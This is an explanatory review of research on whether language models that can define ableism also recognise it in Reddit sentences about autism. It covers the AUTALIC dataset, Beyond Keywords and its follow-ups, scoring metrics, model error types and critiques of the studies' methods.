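# Whether language models that can define ableism also recognise it in real sentences

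## Ableist speech and the two abilities being compared

Ableism is prejudice against disabled people, ranging from slurs and threats to remarks meant as compliments. Disabled people meet a good deal of it online, where software, including large language models, now does much of the moderating. These models are programs trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write prose and sort sentences into categories. A model that can competently explain what ableism is may still misjudge whether a real forum comment is ableist. Researchers have begun to study this gap, mostly with sentences about autism.

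Errors in automated moderation matter because of its scale. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, reported that a single tool, Google Jigsaw's Perspective, was handling over 500 million requests a day for sites such as Reddit and the New York Times. A moderation model can under-flag, letting ableist comments through, or over-flag, marking harmless ones as ableist. Both errors harm disabled people, since over-flagging may lead a platform to take down a disabled person's own words about disability. For example, one comment explained that a certain word for people with dwarfism is a slur, and Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama rated it as far more ableist than disabled readers did.

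### What makes a sentence ableist

Much of the autism research uses a definition of ableism from the Center for Disability Rights, an American advocacy organisation. In *#Ableism*, a post on the organisation's blog, Leah Smith defines ableism as beliefs and practices that devalue disabled people or discriminate against them, whether their disability is physical, intellectual or psychiatric. She adds that it often rests "on the assumption that disabled people need to be 'fixed'". Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) gave that definition to the people who labelled *AUTALIC*, a dataset of 2,400 Reddit sentences about autism.

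The definition does not require hostility. People often mean well when they assume that a disabled person needs fixing. Smith traces this assumption to the medical model of disability, the view that disability is a defect in a person that doctors should treat or cure. She writes that nondisabled people often ask disabled people how many surgeries they have had, and that they don't know what to say when she asks for their own medical history in return.

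For autism, the main rival to the medical model is neurodiversity, the view that autism and other neurotypes (kinds of brain) are valid human variation. The AUTALIC annotators learned to contrast neurodiversity with neuronormativity, the belief that the typical brain is normal and all others fall short. Someone can hold the neurodiversity view and still think that autism disables people. In *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe*, Keating, Hickman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 654 autistic adults. Of these, 79.8% were happy to call autism a neurological or brain difference and 62.4% a disability, but only 1.7% accepted "disease". Medical vocabulary does not make a sentence ableist on its own. The AUTALIC annotators were instructed not to label sentences like "I need therapy" as ableist when people use such terms about themselves.

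Explicit ableism includes slurs, threats and talk of eugenics. Implicit ableism uses pity, false praise or intrusive questions instead. Phutane and colleagues gathered 175 ableist comments from social media and from disabled people's accounts in earlier research, and classed 113 of them, or 65%, as implicit. One tells an autistic person to think of autism as a gift because it makes people smart. Another tells a blind person that their fashion sense is good for someone who is blind. Because the researchers searched for complaints about ableism, the 65% is not an estimate of how much ableism online is implicit, but it does show that much of what disabled people object to contains no offensive word.

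### Reclaimed words

An offensive word also doesn't reliably show that a sentence is ableist, because the same word can describe, insult or express pride. *The Case of 'Autistic'* (Cepollaro, Jorba and Petrolini, 2026) traces all three uses of "autistic". Doctors and researchers use it as a description. Other speakers use it to insult autistic people for being autistic, or anyone who seems to fit the stereotype. McFarline (2025), in *Young people's perspectives on the pejorative use of the term "autistic"*, coded more than 42,000 messages from the streaming site Twitch and 2,900 tweets to study how "autistic" and "sperg" circulate as slurs and memes, often with little connection to the diagnosis. Many autistic people call themselves "autistic" with pride, partly to answer the insult and partly to reject "person with autism", which some of them hear as a euphemism for something shameful.

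Philosophers call taking over a hostile word in this way reclamation. *Binary Boys* (de Hooge, 2019) describes how disabled people reclaimed "crip", from "cripple". The word that causes the most trouble in the autism studies is "aspie", from Asperger's syndrome, a diagnosis that psychiatrists have since merged into autism. The AUTALIC guide lists it as a name that some autistic people use for themselves. Only 18.0% of the respondents to Keating and colleagues were happy to use "Aspie", compared with 79.5% for "autistic person".

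De Hooge, who is autistic, attributes part of the dislike to Hans Asperger's collaboration with a Nazi programme that killed disabled people, and to "Aspie supremacy", activists' term for ranking a supposedly high-functioning type of autistic person above other autistic people and everyone else. Some of the autistic adolescents in *It's part of me* also used this ranking when describing themselves, choosing labels such as "high functioning" to distance themselves from autistic people who need more support.

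Whether the speaker is autistic matters a great deal, but it does not settle every case. "I'm an aspie" is plain self-description. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, discuss a writer who reports being "very low on the scale" and therefore "basically normal". Human annotators judged that sentence ableist because it equates being less autistic with being normal.

### "At least I am not autistic"

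The AUTALIC annotators practised on two sentences, "I am not autistic" and "At least I am not autistic". Both report the same fact about the speaker, but the second offers it as a consolation. People console themselves with having escaped something bad, so the speaker takes it for granted that being autistic is bad without saying so. A program that only searched for charged vocabulary would miss this difference, because "autistic" appears in both sentences and neither "at" nor "least" has anything to do with disability.

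Saying that someone is not autistic can still insult autistic people. Cepollaro and colleagues quote a forum thread in which a man who has just lost his mother worries that his confused feelings make him "autistic or something", and another user assures him that he isn't being autistic. The reassurance is friendly, but it still treats autism as something to avoid. Slurs also remain insulting when negated, whereas saying that someone is not a jerk insults nobody. Cepollaro and colleagues conclude that the insult comes from the context, including what speakers commonly assume about autism, because the word itself is common in medical journals and doesn't offend there.

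Context can also reverse a first reading. Suppose an autistic woman writes that her brother-in-law answered the news of her diagnosis with "at least I am not autistic", and that she has stopped inviting him. She is quoting the ableist sentence to condemn it. For reasons like this, Rizvi and colleagues had the AUTALIC annotators judge one sentence at a time but also showed them the sentences before and after it, where these existed. Read alone, one of their examples could have come from an activist attacking the medical model or from a believer in it. The surrounding sentences showed that the writer was repeating the debunked story that vaccines cause autism.

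When the surrounding sentences did not show whether a writer who used a functioning label ("high-functioning" or "low-functioning") was autistic, annotators marked the sentence as not ableist. The writer might have been a self-diagnosed person looking for advice, and flagging the post would then have been unfair censorship. This is a sensible policy for moderators, but it means that some of the annotations reflect a decision about which mistake to risk, as well as a judgement about the sentence.

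### Knowing the concept and recognising the case

Conceptual knowledge here means the ability to define or explain ableism and answer general questions about it. Recognition means correctly judging whether a given sentence is ableist. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi and colleagues set out to measure the two separately. They had reason to distrust good results on conceptual knowledge, because a model may have been trained on the standard questionnaires about attitudes to autism and so be able to give the approved answers without understanding them.

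A model can do well or badly at each, which makes four cases.

| | Judges sentences correctly | Judges sentences wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Defines ableism correctly** | Has both abilities | The gap |
| **Defines ableism wrongly** | Recognises what it cannot explain | Has neither ability |

A model has the gap only if it defines ableism correctly but misjudges sentences. A model that fails at both has a simpler problem, which a better definition might fix. It is also possible to recognise ableism without being able to define it. Many people can tell that a remark is patronising but can't explain why, and a simple classifier trained on labelled sentences may sort them well but cannot define anything.

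A gap between defining ableism and recognising it is easy to suspect but rather hard to demonstrate, because the same model has to pass a test of the concept and then misjudge sentences that the concept is enough to classify. If one study finds that some models explain ableism well, and another finds that different models misjudge sentences, the two findings don't show that any of those models has the gap.

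This second requirement rules out many errors. A model that defines ableism as hatred of disabled people might label a comment congratulating someone for being brave enough to live with a disability as not ableist. The model would be applying its definition correctly, but the definition is wrong. Another model might flag "I'm an aspie" because it lacks the information that autistic people use the word for themselves, which no definition of ableism would supply.

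Informed people disagree about some sentences. One in AUTALIC, which split the trained annotators, recommends applied behavioural analysis, a therapy meant to reduce autistic behaviours, for "low-functioning" autistic people. Disagreeing with the majority on that sentence doesn't show that a model can't apply the concept. "At least I am not autistic", with no context to suggest a quotation or a joke, is a much fairer test, because anyone who accepts that ableism includes devaluing disabled people needs nothing more to judge it.

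Recognising ableism is also separate from how a model behaves when it writes. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models rejected stereotypes when questioned directly, but used them or refused to answer when told to take on a persona, such as a disabled person. A model that behaves this way could still judge other people's sentences well.

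### How researchers score recognition

To score recognition, researchers compare a model's answers with reference labels, the human judgements that count as correct. For example, a test might contain 100 invented sentences about autism, 10 of them ableist, about the same proportion as in AUTALIC. A model might flag 15 of the 100 as ableist.

| | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
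| **Ableist** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Not ableist** | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are truly ableist: 6 of 15, or 0.40. Recall is the share of ableist sentences that the model flags: 6 of 10, or 0.60. Over-flagging lowers precision and under-flagging lowers recall. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48

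F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays near the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. That strategy would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of only 0.18.

F1 also depends on the proportion of ableist sentences in the test set, so scores from test sets with different proportions are not directly comparable. If the same model is given 50 ableist and 50 harmless sentences and errs at the same rates as before, it flags 30 of the ableist ones and 5 of the harmless ones. Its precision rises to 0.86 and its F1 to 0.71, although the model has not improved.

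Plain accuracy is worse. The model in the table gets 87 sentences right out of 100, and a model that never flags anything gets 90. Kappa deals with this by taking out the agreement that chance would produce. The model flags 15% of the sentences and the reference labels mark 10% as ableist. Two raters working at random at those rates would agree on "ableist" 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 of the time and on "not ableist" 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 of the time, which makes 0.78 together. The actual agreement is 0.87, so:

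kappa = (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.41

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the model that never flags scores exactly 0.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss's kappa extends it to larger groups. Researchers use both to check people as well as models. Members of Phutane's team reached a kappa of 0.59 when they sorted comments into explicit and implicit. The AUTALIC annotators, after training, averaged 0.25 on whether a sentence was ableist, and readers need that figure to interpret a model's score against their labels.

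## Studies that test a model's general understanding alongside its judgements

*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi and colleagues, May 2025) is the most direct attempt to examine both abilities in the same models. The researchers had four language models label real sentences about autism under different instructions. Some instructions were meant to draw out what a model already understands about autistic people's views, and others to show how it handles actual cases. The researchers concluded that two of the models had the understanding but failed to apply it consistently. However, they measured understanding indirectly and did not ask any model what ableism is, so the result resembles, but does not directly show, a gap between defining ableism and recognising it.

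### The design of *Beyond Keywords*

The team chose small models that it had the resources to run: Gemma-2, with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), Llama-3, with 8 billion, and Mistral and DeepSeek-LLM, with 7 billion each. The models had to label 2,121 AUTALIC sentences as 1 (ableist toward autistic people) or 0 (not ableist) and justify each label in under five words.

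The AUTALIC annotators had also taken three psychological tests, which the researchers used to group the annotators by viewpoint. One of these, the Societal Attitudes Toward Autism scale (SATA), measures the attitudes people openly state. Its 16 items include statements that people with autism should not have children and that they should have the opportunity to go to university. A higher score means more acceptance.

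The implicit association test (IAT) is designed to detect attitudes that people don't state. Participants use two keys to sort words as fast as they can. In some rounds "autism spectrum" shares a key with unpleasant words such as "awkward", and in others with pleasant words such as "friendly". People who sort faster when "autism spectrum" shares a key with the unpleasant words score as biased. Because the test relies on human reaction times, only the annotators took it.

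The Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) measures autistic traits using 50 statements about oneself, such as one about noticing small sounds that others miss. A score of 26 or more suggests that someone might be autistic.

From these scores the researchers defined four viewpoints and wrote two prompts for each.

| Viewpoint | Persona prompt: "You are an annotator who..." | Prompt with material to follow |
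|---|---|---|
| Accepting of autism | scored very high on the SATA | The SATA itself, with answers and an explanation |
| Biased against autistic people | scored very low on the SATA | Labels from annotators with high SATA and IAT bias |
| Autistic | scored very high on the AQ | Labels from annotators with an AQ of 38 or more |
| Non-autistic | scored very low on the AQ | Labels from annotators with an AQ of 14 to 19 |

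With a persona prompt, a model can rely only on its training. If it is told to act as a high-AQ annotator and labels sentences much as those annotators do, it has presumably learned something about how such people read. The researchers called this part of the experiment "perception" and the part with added material "reality".

The researchers judged that DeepSeek and Mistral had "a solid conceptual understanding of autistic perspectives" but did not apply it consistently to real examples. Gemma was better at reproducing the labels of biased annotators. Overall, the models matched the labels of biased annotators more closely than those of accepting or autistic annotators, often because they judged sentences by keywords. Giving the models personas or examples did not bring them much closer to the autistic community's judgements.

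### What counted as understanding

The model labels sentences in both columns of the table, so the study compared two ways of prompting for recognition. A model that does worse with the added material may be bad at learning from examples, which is a different weakness from failing to apply a concept it already has.

The results for DeepSeek show that this measure is hard to interpret. Rizvi and colleagues credited the model with a solid grasp of autistic perspectives, but they also listed it, with Gemma and Llama, among the models that struggled to conceptualise the perspectives of people who accept autistic people. If both prompts measured an understanding of ableism, it would be odd for a model to have that understanding when playing an autistic annotator but not when playing an annotator who accepts autistic people.

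Asking a model to play a biased annotator is an even stranger test, because the model has to give wrong answers on purpose to do well. A model that knew exactly what ableism is might be very good at this. Gemma's success with biased labels may reflect bias, but it could also reflect a reasonable understanding of what biased people overlook.

The viewpoints come from few people, as AUTALIC had only nine annotators. "Biased" meant a combined SATA and IAT score between 0.51 and 1.22 standard deviations above the group's average. The researchers described their annotators as notably accepting of autistic people, so someone in the biased set could still hold fairly accepting views. Most of the participants were college students in computing-related programmes.

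The size of any gap is hard to judge because the team converted its measure of agreement with annotators, Fleiss's kappa, to z-scores, which express how far a value lies from the average of its set, in standard deviations. Four models with kappas of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, all close to chance, would get z-scores of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Four excellent models with kappas of 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88 would get exactly the same z-scores. A high z-score for "understanding" therefore means only that a model did better than whatever it was compared with. The paper's "sensitivity" is how often a model answered "ableist", so over-flagging raises it.

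Some of the counts are inconsistent. Each annotator labelled 1,121 sentences and each model 2,121, which may be a mistake or may mean that each annotator saw only part of the set. More seriously, the researchers described 284 sentences both as test sets and as examples kept apart from the sentences the models had to label. The caption to their main chart then gives the models' agreement with annotators "for 284 sentences". If these were the same sentences, the models were tested on sentences whose answers were supposed to be in some of the prompts.

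The examples may also not have reached the models at all. Rizvi and colleagues wrote that they appended them to the prompt, but the prompt they printed tells the model to use "[FILENAME]" as its guide. A model run on a researcher's own computer receives only the text in its prompt, so a file name alone would not give it the file's contents. The team may well have pasted in the contents and shortened the prompt for print. But if only the file name went in, the models never received the examples, and the finding that examples barely helped would be unsurprising. The group's 2026 prompts are clearer because they mark where the examples go.

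Finally, some of the inconsistency may be noise. In a sample of 100 justifications, 20% of the sentences got a different label or different reasoning when the same model labelled them again, in a new order and with two possible labels instead of three. A model with a good concept of ableism could therefore still appear to apply it inconsistently.

*Beyond Keywords* is fairly good evidence that small models of that generation recognised anti-autistic ableism poorly. Their agreement with annotators stayed low whatever the prompt, and the researchers' examples include some plain mistakes. The paper is much weaker evidence that the models understood ableism.

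### Stated attitudes and approved answers

The four models also filled in the SATA and the AQ. Both questionnaires may have been in the models' training data. Rizvi and colleagues also pointed to earlier work in which language models, like people, tended to give socially desirable answers on personality tests.

A high SATA score is therefore weak evidence of a settled attitude. It is slightly better evidence of conceptual knowledge, because a model that slants its answers towards acceptance can tell to some extent which ones count as accepting, unless it has memorised them. But the model may not tend to use that knowledge when it isn't being asked about attitudes.

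On the AQ, none of the four models reached the threshold that suggests autism. The team thought the models might avoid identifying with autism because they have learned the stigma around it. A simpler explanation is that the AQ covers experiences a language model doesn't have, such as noticing small sounds, so its answers reflect the kind of respondent it imitates.

*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) looked for unstated views in simulated conversations. The researchers had ChatGPT play groups of autistic and non-autistic characters who worked on shared tasks and then answered interview questions. ChatGPT's responses reflected an assumption that autistic people are socially dependent. A model with that assumption could still label a sentence about dependence correctly, but the result fits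 the idea that a model's writing can contain views absent from its stated opinions.

### Whether models know the facts about autism

In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) found that the chatbots they tested accepted myths about autism more often than people did. They argue that a model's understanding of autism may therefore be wrong. If so, there may be no gap between understanding and judgement to explain, because the model would be applying false information.

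The researchers wrote 28 statements, 18 myths and 10 facts, with two of the facts repeated as a consistency check. One myth is that autistic people have no empathy, and one fact is that many autistic people can and want to form social relationships. In May 2025, 178 people living in Spain rated their agreement with the statements on a five-point scale. Most of them had a university degree, and about a fifth were close to someone with autism. The researchers put the same statements to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

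The published error rates were 36.2% for people and an average of 44.8% for the models (41.6% for GPT-4, 44.1% for Claude and 48.7% for Gemini). People did significantly better on 18 items. According to the researchers, the models were good at rejecting well-publicised errors, such as the claim that screen use causes autism, but worse on items about autistic people's emotional and social lives. They suggest that people learn about empathy from knowing autistic people, while a model has only text, much of it written about autistic people by others.

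That account is plausible, and it would matter for ableism, since denying someone's capacity for affection is a common way of devaluing them. But the paper's headline numbers don't match its own figures for how many people agreed with each statement. On average, about 22% agreed with each myth and about 28% failed to agree with each fact. That makes the overall error rate roughly 24%, well below the published 36.2%.

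The discrepancy may come from averaging agreement over true and false statements alike. For people, that average is 37%, close to the published figure, but it isn't an error rate, because 8 of the 26 distinct statements are true and a person who got everything right would score 31%. If the models' 44.8% was calculated the same way, it is a poor measure of how many myths they agreed with. The paper doesn't report the models' results for each statement, so readers can't recompute their score from it.

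The study also scored people and models differently. It counted a person who marked 2 on the five-point scale, for mild disagreement, as rejecting the myth entirely. It recorded the models' answers as percentages of agreement, so a model that mildly disagreed with every myth could accumulate errors that a person who did the same would not. The researchers noticed that Claude tended to avoid blunt statements.

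Chatbots have done much better in studies where specialists graded their written answers. Rakap, Gulboy and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot 44 questions parents often have, also in May 2025. Averaged over correctness, clarity and conciseness, the English answers scored between 3.63 and 3.97 out of 4. The lowest result was 3.30, for Copilot in Turkish.

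*LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers* (Akhund, Alsaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 24 questions chosen for parents in Saudi Arabia. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.96 out of 3 for accuracy, GPT-4o 2.79 and DeepSeek-V3 2.64. The errors clustered around how common autism is in Saudi Arabia, genetic risk and the cost of treatment, which are not closely related to the myths that feed prejudice.

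However, accuracy depends on how the question is asked. In *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Nădășan, Păroiu and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots in English. Accuracy averaged 8.3 out of 10 for questions about 24 topics asked one at a time, but 6.0 for a single broad question about what a parent should know. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which took off points for missing detail, but the result still suggests that a chatbot can leave out a fact it would give if asked directly.

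The large chatbots of 2025 probably got most of the basic facts about autism right. That doesn't show that they understood ableism, because someone can be accurate about autism and still assume that autistic people need fixing. The raters in these studies were researchers, doctors and education specialists who were checking information for parents, and nobody asked the chatbots what makes a remark demeaning.

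Rakap and colleagues judged that between 57% and 71% of the English answers used mainly medical language, and almost none used mainly neurodiversity-affirming language. Akhund and colleagues found a mixture of the two in all three of their models. These mixed answers were less medical than the prompt, which introduced the user as the parent of a child "possibly suffering from autism". The study's own scoring guide gives "suffering from autism" as an example of deficit-based language, so the prompt may have pushed the answers towards medical language.

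Medical wording is not necessarily ableist, but a model that treats it as neutral language for autism may be less likely to recognise when a sentence uses it to demean someone. *Beyond Keywords* reported this kind of mistake. But its models were much smaller than these chatbots, and GPT-4o's good factual answers don't show that Mistral 7B understood the concept it misapplied.

### Scoring a definition and a judgement in the same model

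No published study appears to score both a model's definition of ableism and the same model's judgements of sentences. One may exist, since the literature is scattered across computing, medicine and disability studies, but none of the work described here does both.

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) probably comes closest to testing a model's general understanding alongside its judgements. The study compared GPT-4o's annotations of ableist language with annotations by trained members of the disability community. Disabled participants then evaluated both sets. They agreed with the two about equally, but significantly preferred the model's annotations for their consistent narrative and accessible style. They also valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human annotations.

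This counts against a large gap between GPT-4o's ability to define ableism and its ability to recognise it, at least when the model is asked to point out ableist language and explain the problem. But explaining what is wrong with one phrase is easier than defining ableism broadly enough to cover phrases that haven't come up yet. Readers may also like a fluent explanation even when the judgement behind it is unreliable, and the preference that Smith and colleagues found was partly about style.

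Rizvi's doctoral dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), compares prompts that ask about "anti-autistic" speech with prompts about ableism towards autistic people or people with autism. It reports that models fail to recognise "anti-autistic ableism" and "ableism toward autistic people" as the same thing. A person who understood the concept would treat those phrases as interchangeable, so some of the models' trouble may lie in their understanding of the concept rather than in how they apply it. Alternatively, the models may understand the concept but respond inconsistently to small changes in wording.

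A simple study could separate these possibilities. Researchers could ask each model to define ableism several times and have disabled judges grade the definitions without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers would then ask the same models to label clear cases such as "At least I am not autistic", varying the wording of the question and repeating each sentence to measure noise.

Results for models released in 2026 also seem to be missing. The two July 2026 papers on chatbot accuracy describe systems questioned between April and July 2025, including GPT-4o, which Smith and colleagues also used. The ten models that Rizvi and colleagues asked to rewrite autistic people's posts in 2026 had between 135 million and 20 billion parameters. The most capable systems now in use may be better than any of these at both defining and recognising ableism, but these studies don't measure whether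 the two abilities have improved together.

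## Classification of labelled sentences about autism

Researchers have measured recognition much more thoroughly than conceptual knowledge, and most of the work on autism uses AUTALIC. Models score badly on it, and the small ones do little better than a program that flags every sentence, mainly because they flag far too many. But the human annotators disagreed with one another so often that model errors don't fully explain the low scores.

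### The sentences and their labels

In January 2024 Rizvi and colleagues searched Reddit for 20 terms, including "autis*" (which finds both "autism" and "autistic"), "ABA", "aspie*" and a few insults. Their dataset, AUTALIC, contains 2,400 sentences from 192 forums, along with the sentence after each one and, for 2,014 of them, the sentence before. The two forums that supplied the most sentences, r/Aspergers and r/Autism, are about autism. Reddit's search also favours popular posts, and the posts in the dataset had about 1,600 likes on average. AUTALIC therefore probably contains more self-description and less open abuse than a moderator's queue of reported comments.

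Nine trained undergraduates labelled the sentences, with three people assigned to each. They could choose "ableist", "not ableist" or "needs more context". The last label also covered sentences unrelated to autism, such as posts about the video game *Read Only Memories: NEURODIVER*, which the search for "neurodiver*" had brought in. Of the 7,200 labels, 1,023 (14%) were "ableist" and 595 (8%) were "needs more context". By majority vote, 242 sentences (10%) were ableist. The researchers merged "needs more context" into "not ableist" for scoring, so a model is marked wrong if it flags a sentence that the annotators couldn't judge without more context.

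### Scores by model and by wording

The models answered three questions about each sentence: whether it was "ableist toward people with autism", "anti-autistic" or "ableist toward autistic people". They saw the neighbouring sentences but no labelled examples (a zero-shot test). One version of the AUTALIC paper gives results for six models, averaged over the three questions. The last column below is calculated from the precision and recall.

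| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of all sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.36 | about 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.24 | about 39% |
| Aya-23 8B | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.24 | about 44% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.22 | about 83% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.22 | about 29% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.21 | about 74% |

GPT-4o clearly performed best, although three out of four of its flags were wrong. Gemma and Llama flagged most of the dataset. Flagging all of it would have given an F1 of 0.18, so their results are little evidence that they recognise ableism. Gemma's published F1 should be lower, since its precision and recall give about 0.20. GPT-4o also agreed most with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.28 against an average of 0.10 for all six models. Rizvi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did better because it is much larger.

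In July 2025 Rizvi and colleagues published a version of the paper with different models: Gemma-2, Llama-3, Mistral and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's scores were the most consistent across the three wordings, which the researchers took as a sign that it understood anti-autistic speech more thoroughly.

However, the printed prompt lists all three questions together, and people normally assume that questions asked together have different meanings. "Anti-autistic" is also not quite a synonym for the other two. It suggests opposition to autistic people, whereas ableism includes pity and false praise, so a careful reader could call a patronising compliment ableist but not anti-autistic. Swapping "autistic people" for "people with autism" is a cleaner test.

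A 2026 follow-up by Rizvi and colleagues, *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, lets the wordings be compared separately. Three of its prompts told a model to answer as an autistic person (or "a person with autism") and otherwise differed only in their term for the prejudice. These are the F1 scores.

| Model | "Anti-autistic" | "Ableist toward autistic people" | "Ableist toward people with autism" |
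|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.307 | 0.332 | 0.316 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | 0.248 | 0.235 | 0.220 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.248 |
| Starling 7B | 0.212 | 0.266 | 0.289 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.206 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Dolphin Llama-3 8B | 0.204 | 0.206 | 0.184 |
| Dolphin Mistral 7B | 0.194 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.168 | 0.172 | 0.155 |
| **Mean** | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.230 |

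Switching between "autistic people" and "people with autism" changed no model's F1 by more than 0.023. Differences that small could easily be chance, because all of these models except Llama Guard can answer differently each time they run. Using "anti-autistic" instead of "ableist toward autistic people" lowered Dolphin Mistral's F1 by 0.058 and Starling's by 0.054, but slightly raised Mistral NeMo's.

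Some models seem to attach different meanings to phrases that the researchers treat as equivalent. But this explains little of their poor performance, since every model scored below 0.34 even with its best wording. Steady scores are also weaker evidence of understanding than they appear. For example, Mistral NeMo scored 0.178 with both of the last two wordings but could have flagged different sentences each time.

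### Overall results of the 2026 follow-up

The follow-up tested eight models with seven prompts each, or 56 combinations, on 2,120 AUTALIC sentences. Its reference labels give some annotators more weight than others, and about 13% of the sentences are labelled ableist. Averaged over all 56 combinations, precision was 0.173, recall 0.531, F1 0.237 and kappa 0.118.

In a set of 1,000 sentences, 130 of them ableist, a model with a recall of 0.531 correctly flags 69. If those 69 make up 17.3% of its flags, it flags 399 sentences in total.

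| | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ableist** | 69 | 61 | 130 |
| **Not ableist** | 330 | 540 | 870 |
| **Total** | 399 | 601 | 1,000 |

The table is approximate, because averages over 56 combinations don't have to be consistent with each other. For instance, it implies an accuracy of 0.61, while the published mean is 0.661. Still, it suggests that if a moderator used such a model, about five in six of its flags would be wrong, and it would miss nearly half of the ableist sentences.

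A program that flagged all 1,000 sentences would have a precision of 0.13 and a recall of 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.13 × 1 / (0.13 + 1) = 0.23

The average combination therefore beats this program by less than 0.01. This comparison slightly understates the models' ability, because F1 counts recall as much as precision and so rewards indiscriminate flagging. A program that flagged 399 sentences at random would catch about 52 of the ableist ones and have an F1 of 0.20. The models catch 69 and have a kappa above zero, so they do perform better than chance.

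Scores for single combinations of model and prompt ranged from 0.143 to 0.377. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had the highest average over the seven prompts, at 0.300. It can return only a fixed verdict on a text, so it can't define ableism, but it classified these sentences slightly better than models that can. Gemma 3 had the lowest average, at 0.170. None of the eight models has more than 20 billion parameters.

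### Kinds of error

The evidence on which kinds of sentence models get wrong comes from small samples. For *Beyond Keywords*, six members of the team read 100 model explanations. For *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, three analysts read 92 model outputs. The comparison with two autistic annotators in *Algorithmic Fragility* covers only 15 sentences, drawn from a set that the two had at first labelled differently. Samples like these can reveal a type of mistake but can't show how common it is.

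The models in the follow-up flagged 68% of the instances of reclaimed terms that the annotators closest to the autistic community had left unflagged. In the table above, the average model flags 330 of 870 harmless sentences, or 38%, so a false alarm is much more likely when a sentence contains a reclaimed term.

One of the follow-up's examples is "Is that an aspie thing that it bothers me this much". The output from OpenThinker, a small reasoning model, identified "aspie" as a reclaimed term and the writer as probably autistic, but still flagged the sentence on the grounds that "bothers me this much" reinforced stigma. The prompt had instructed the model to look out for reclaimed terms and had given "Aspie" as the example, so what looks like a clear failure to use the right information may only show the model repeating its instructions. Elsewhere, the paper lists OpenThinker as a model that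 was given only the questionnaires, so it is unclear where this output came from.

Models also treat reported views as the writer's own. An example from Rizvi and colleagues is "Their perspective is that autistic people are broken", where "their perspective" attributes the view to someone else. In *Algorithmic Fragility*, a writer shares a funny story about a mother who keeps denying that the writer is autistic. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the story, and its explanation was that the mother's denial treats autism as a problem. The mother may see autism that way, but the writer is laughing at her.

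Models also make the opposite error, failing to flag language that describes autism as a deficit or an illness. Rizvi and colleagues found that this continued even when models were given 58 labelled examples of such language. They also report that Mistral interpreted the sentence about being "very low on the scale" and therefore "basically normal" as "normalizing" neurotypes, which suggests that it treated "normal" as a positive word and did not account for the comparison.

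Some models also misread figurative speech. One autistic writer compared talking to neurotypical people to a game of chess "with a color I cannot see". Of the four models in *Beyond Keywords*, only Gemma-2 recognised a figure of speech. DeepSeek interpreted the sentence as comparing autism to invisibility, while Llama-3 and Mistral described it as not about autism. Their explanations are wrong, but "not about autism" still leads to the correct label, so a model's score doesn't always reflect such errors. In the follow-up, the newer but smaller Gemma 3 took a joke literally. An autistic writer, annoyed by online polls, had threatened to rotate people's bones by 90 degrees, and Gemma described this as extremely violent language. The joke was in the sentence after the one Gemma had to judge.

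Some mistakes come from missing knowledge. Autism Speaks is an American organisation that many autistic activists criticise for spreading dehumanising stereotypes. When a Reddit user asked "Was autism speak good back in the day", the two autistic annotators recognised the organisation and saw a sincere question about its history. Mistral NeMo interpreted the question as being about how autistic people talk, and most of the models flagged it. AUTALIC's annotators had a glossary that covered organisations like this one, but the models' published prompts contain nothing similar.

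A few outputs misread the text. GPT-OSS Safeguard, an open moderation model from OpenAI, described a long post as containing no reference to autism or any disabled group, although the writer curses everyone on earth, "neurotypical or neurodivergent" included. Whether a curse on all of humanity is ableist is debatable, but the description is false. Other models sometimes gave no usable answer. In the earlier tests on AUTALIC, Gemma-2 refused to label sentences containing the r-word, a slur against people with intellectual disabilities, and Phi-3 refused to label some of the posts about the video game.

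### Keyword reliance

Rizvi and colleagues attribute many of these errors to keyword reliance, meaning that the models judge a sentence by its words and not by who says it, to whom and to what effect. In *Beyond Keywords*, models almost always flagged sentences with slurs, even when the writer was quoting someone in order to disagree. They often failed to flag harmful stereotypes that contained no obviously negative word. They were also up to four times as likely as people to call a sentence explicit or say that it promoted stigma.

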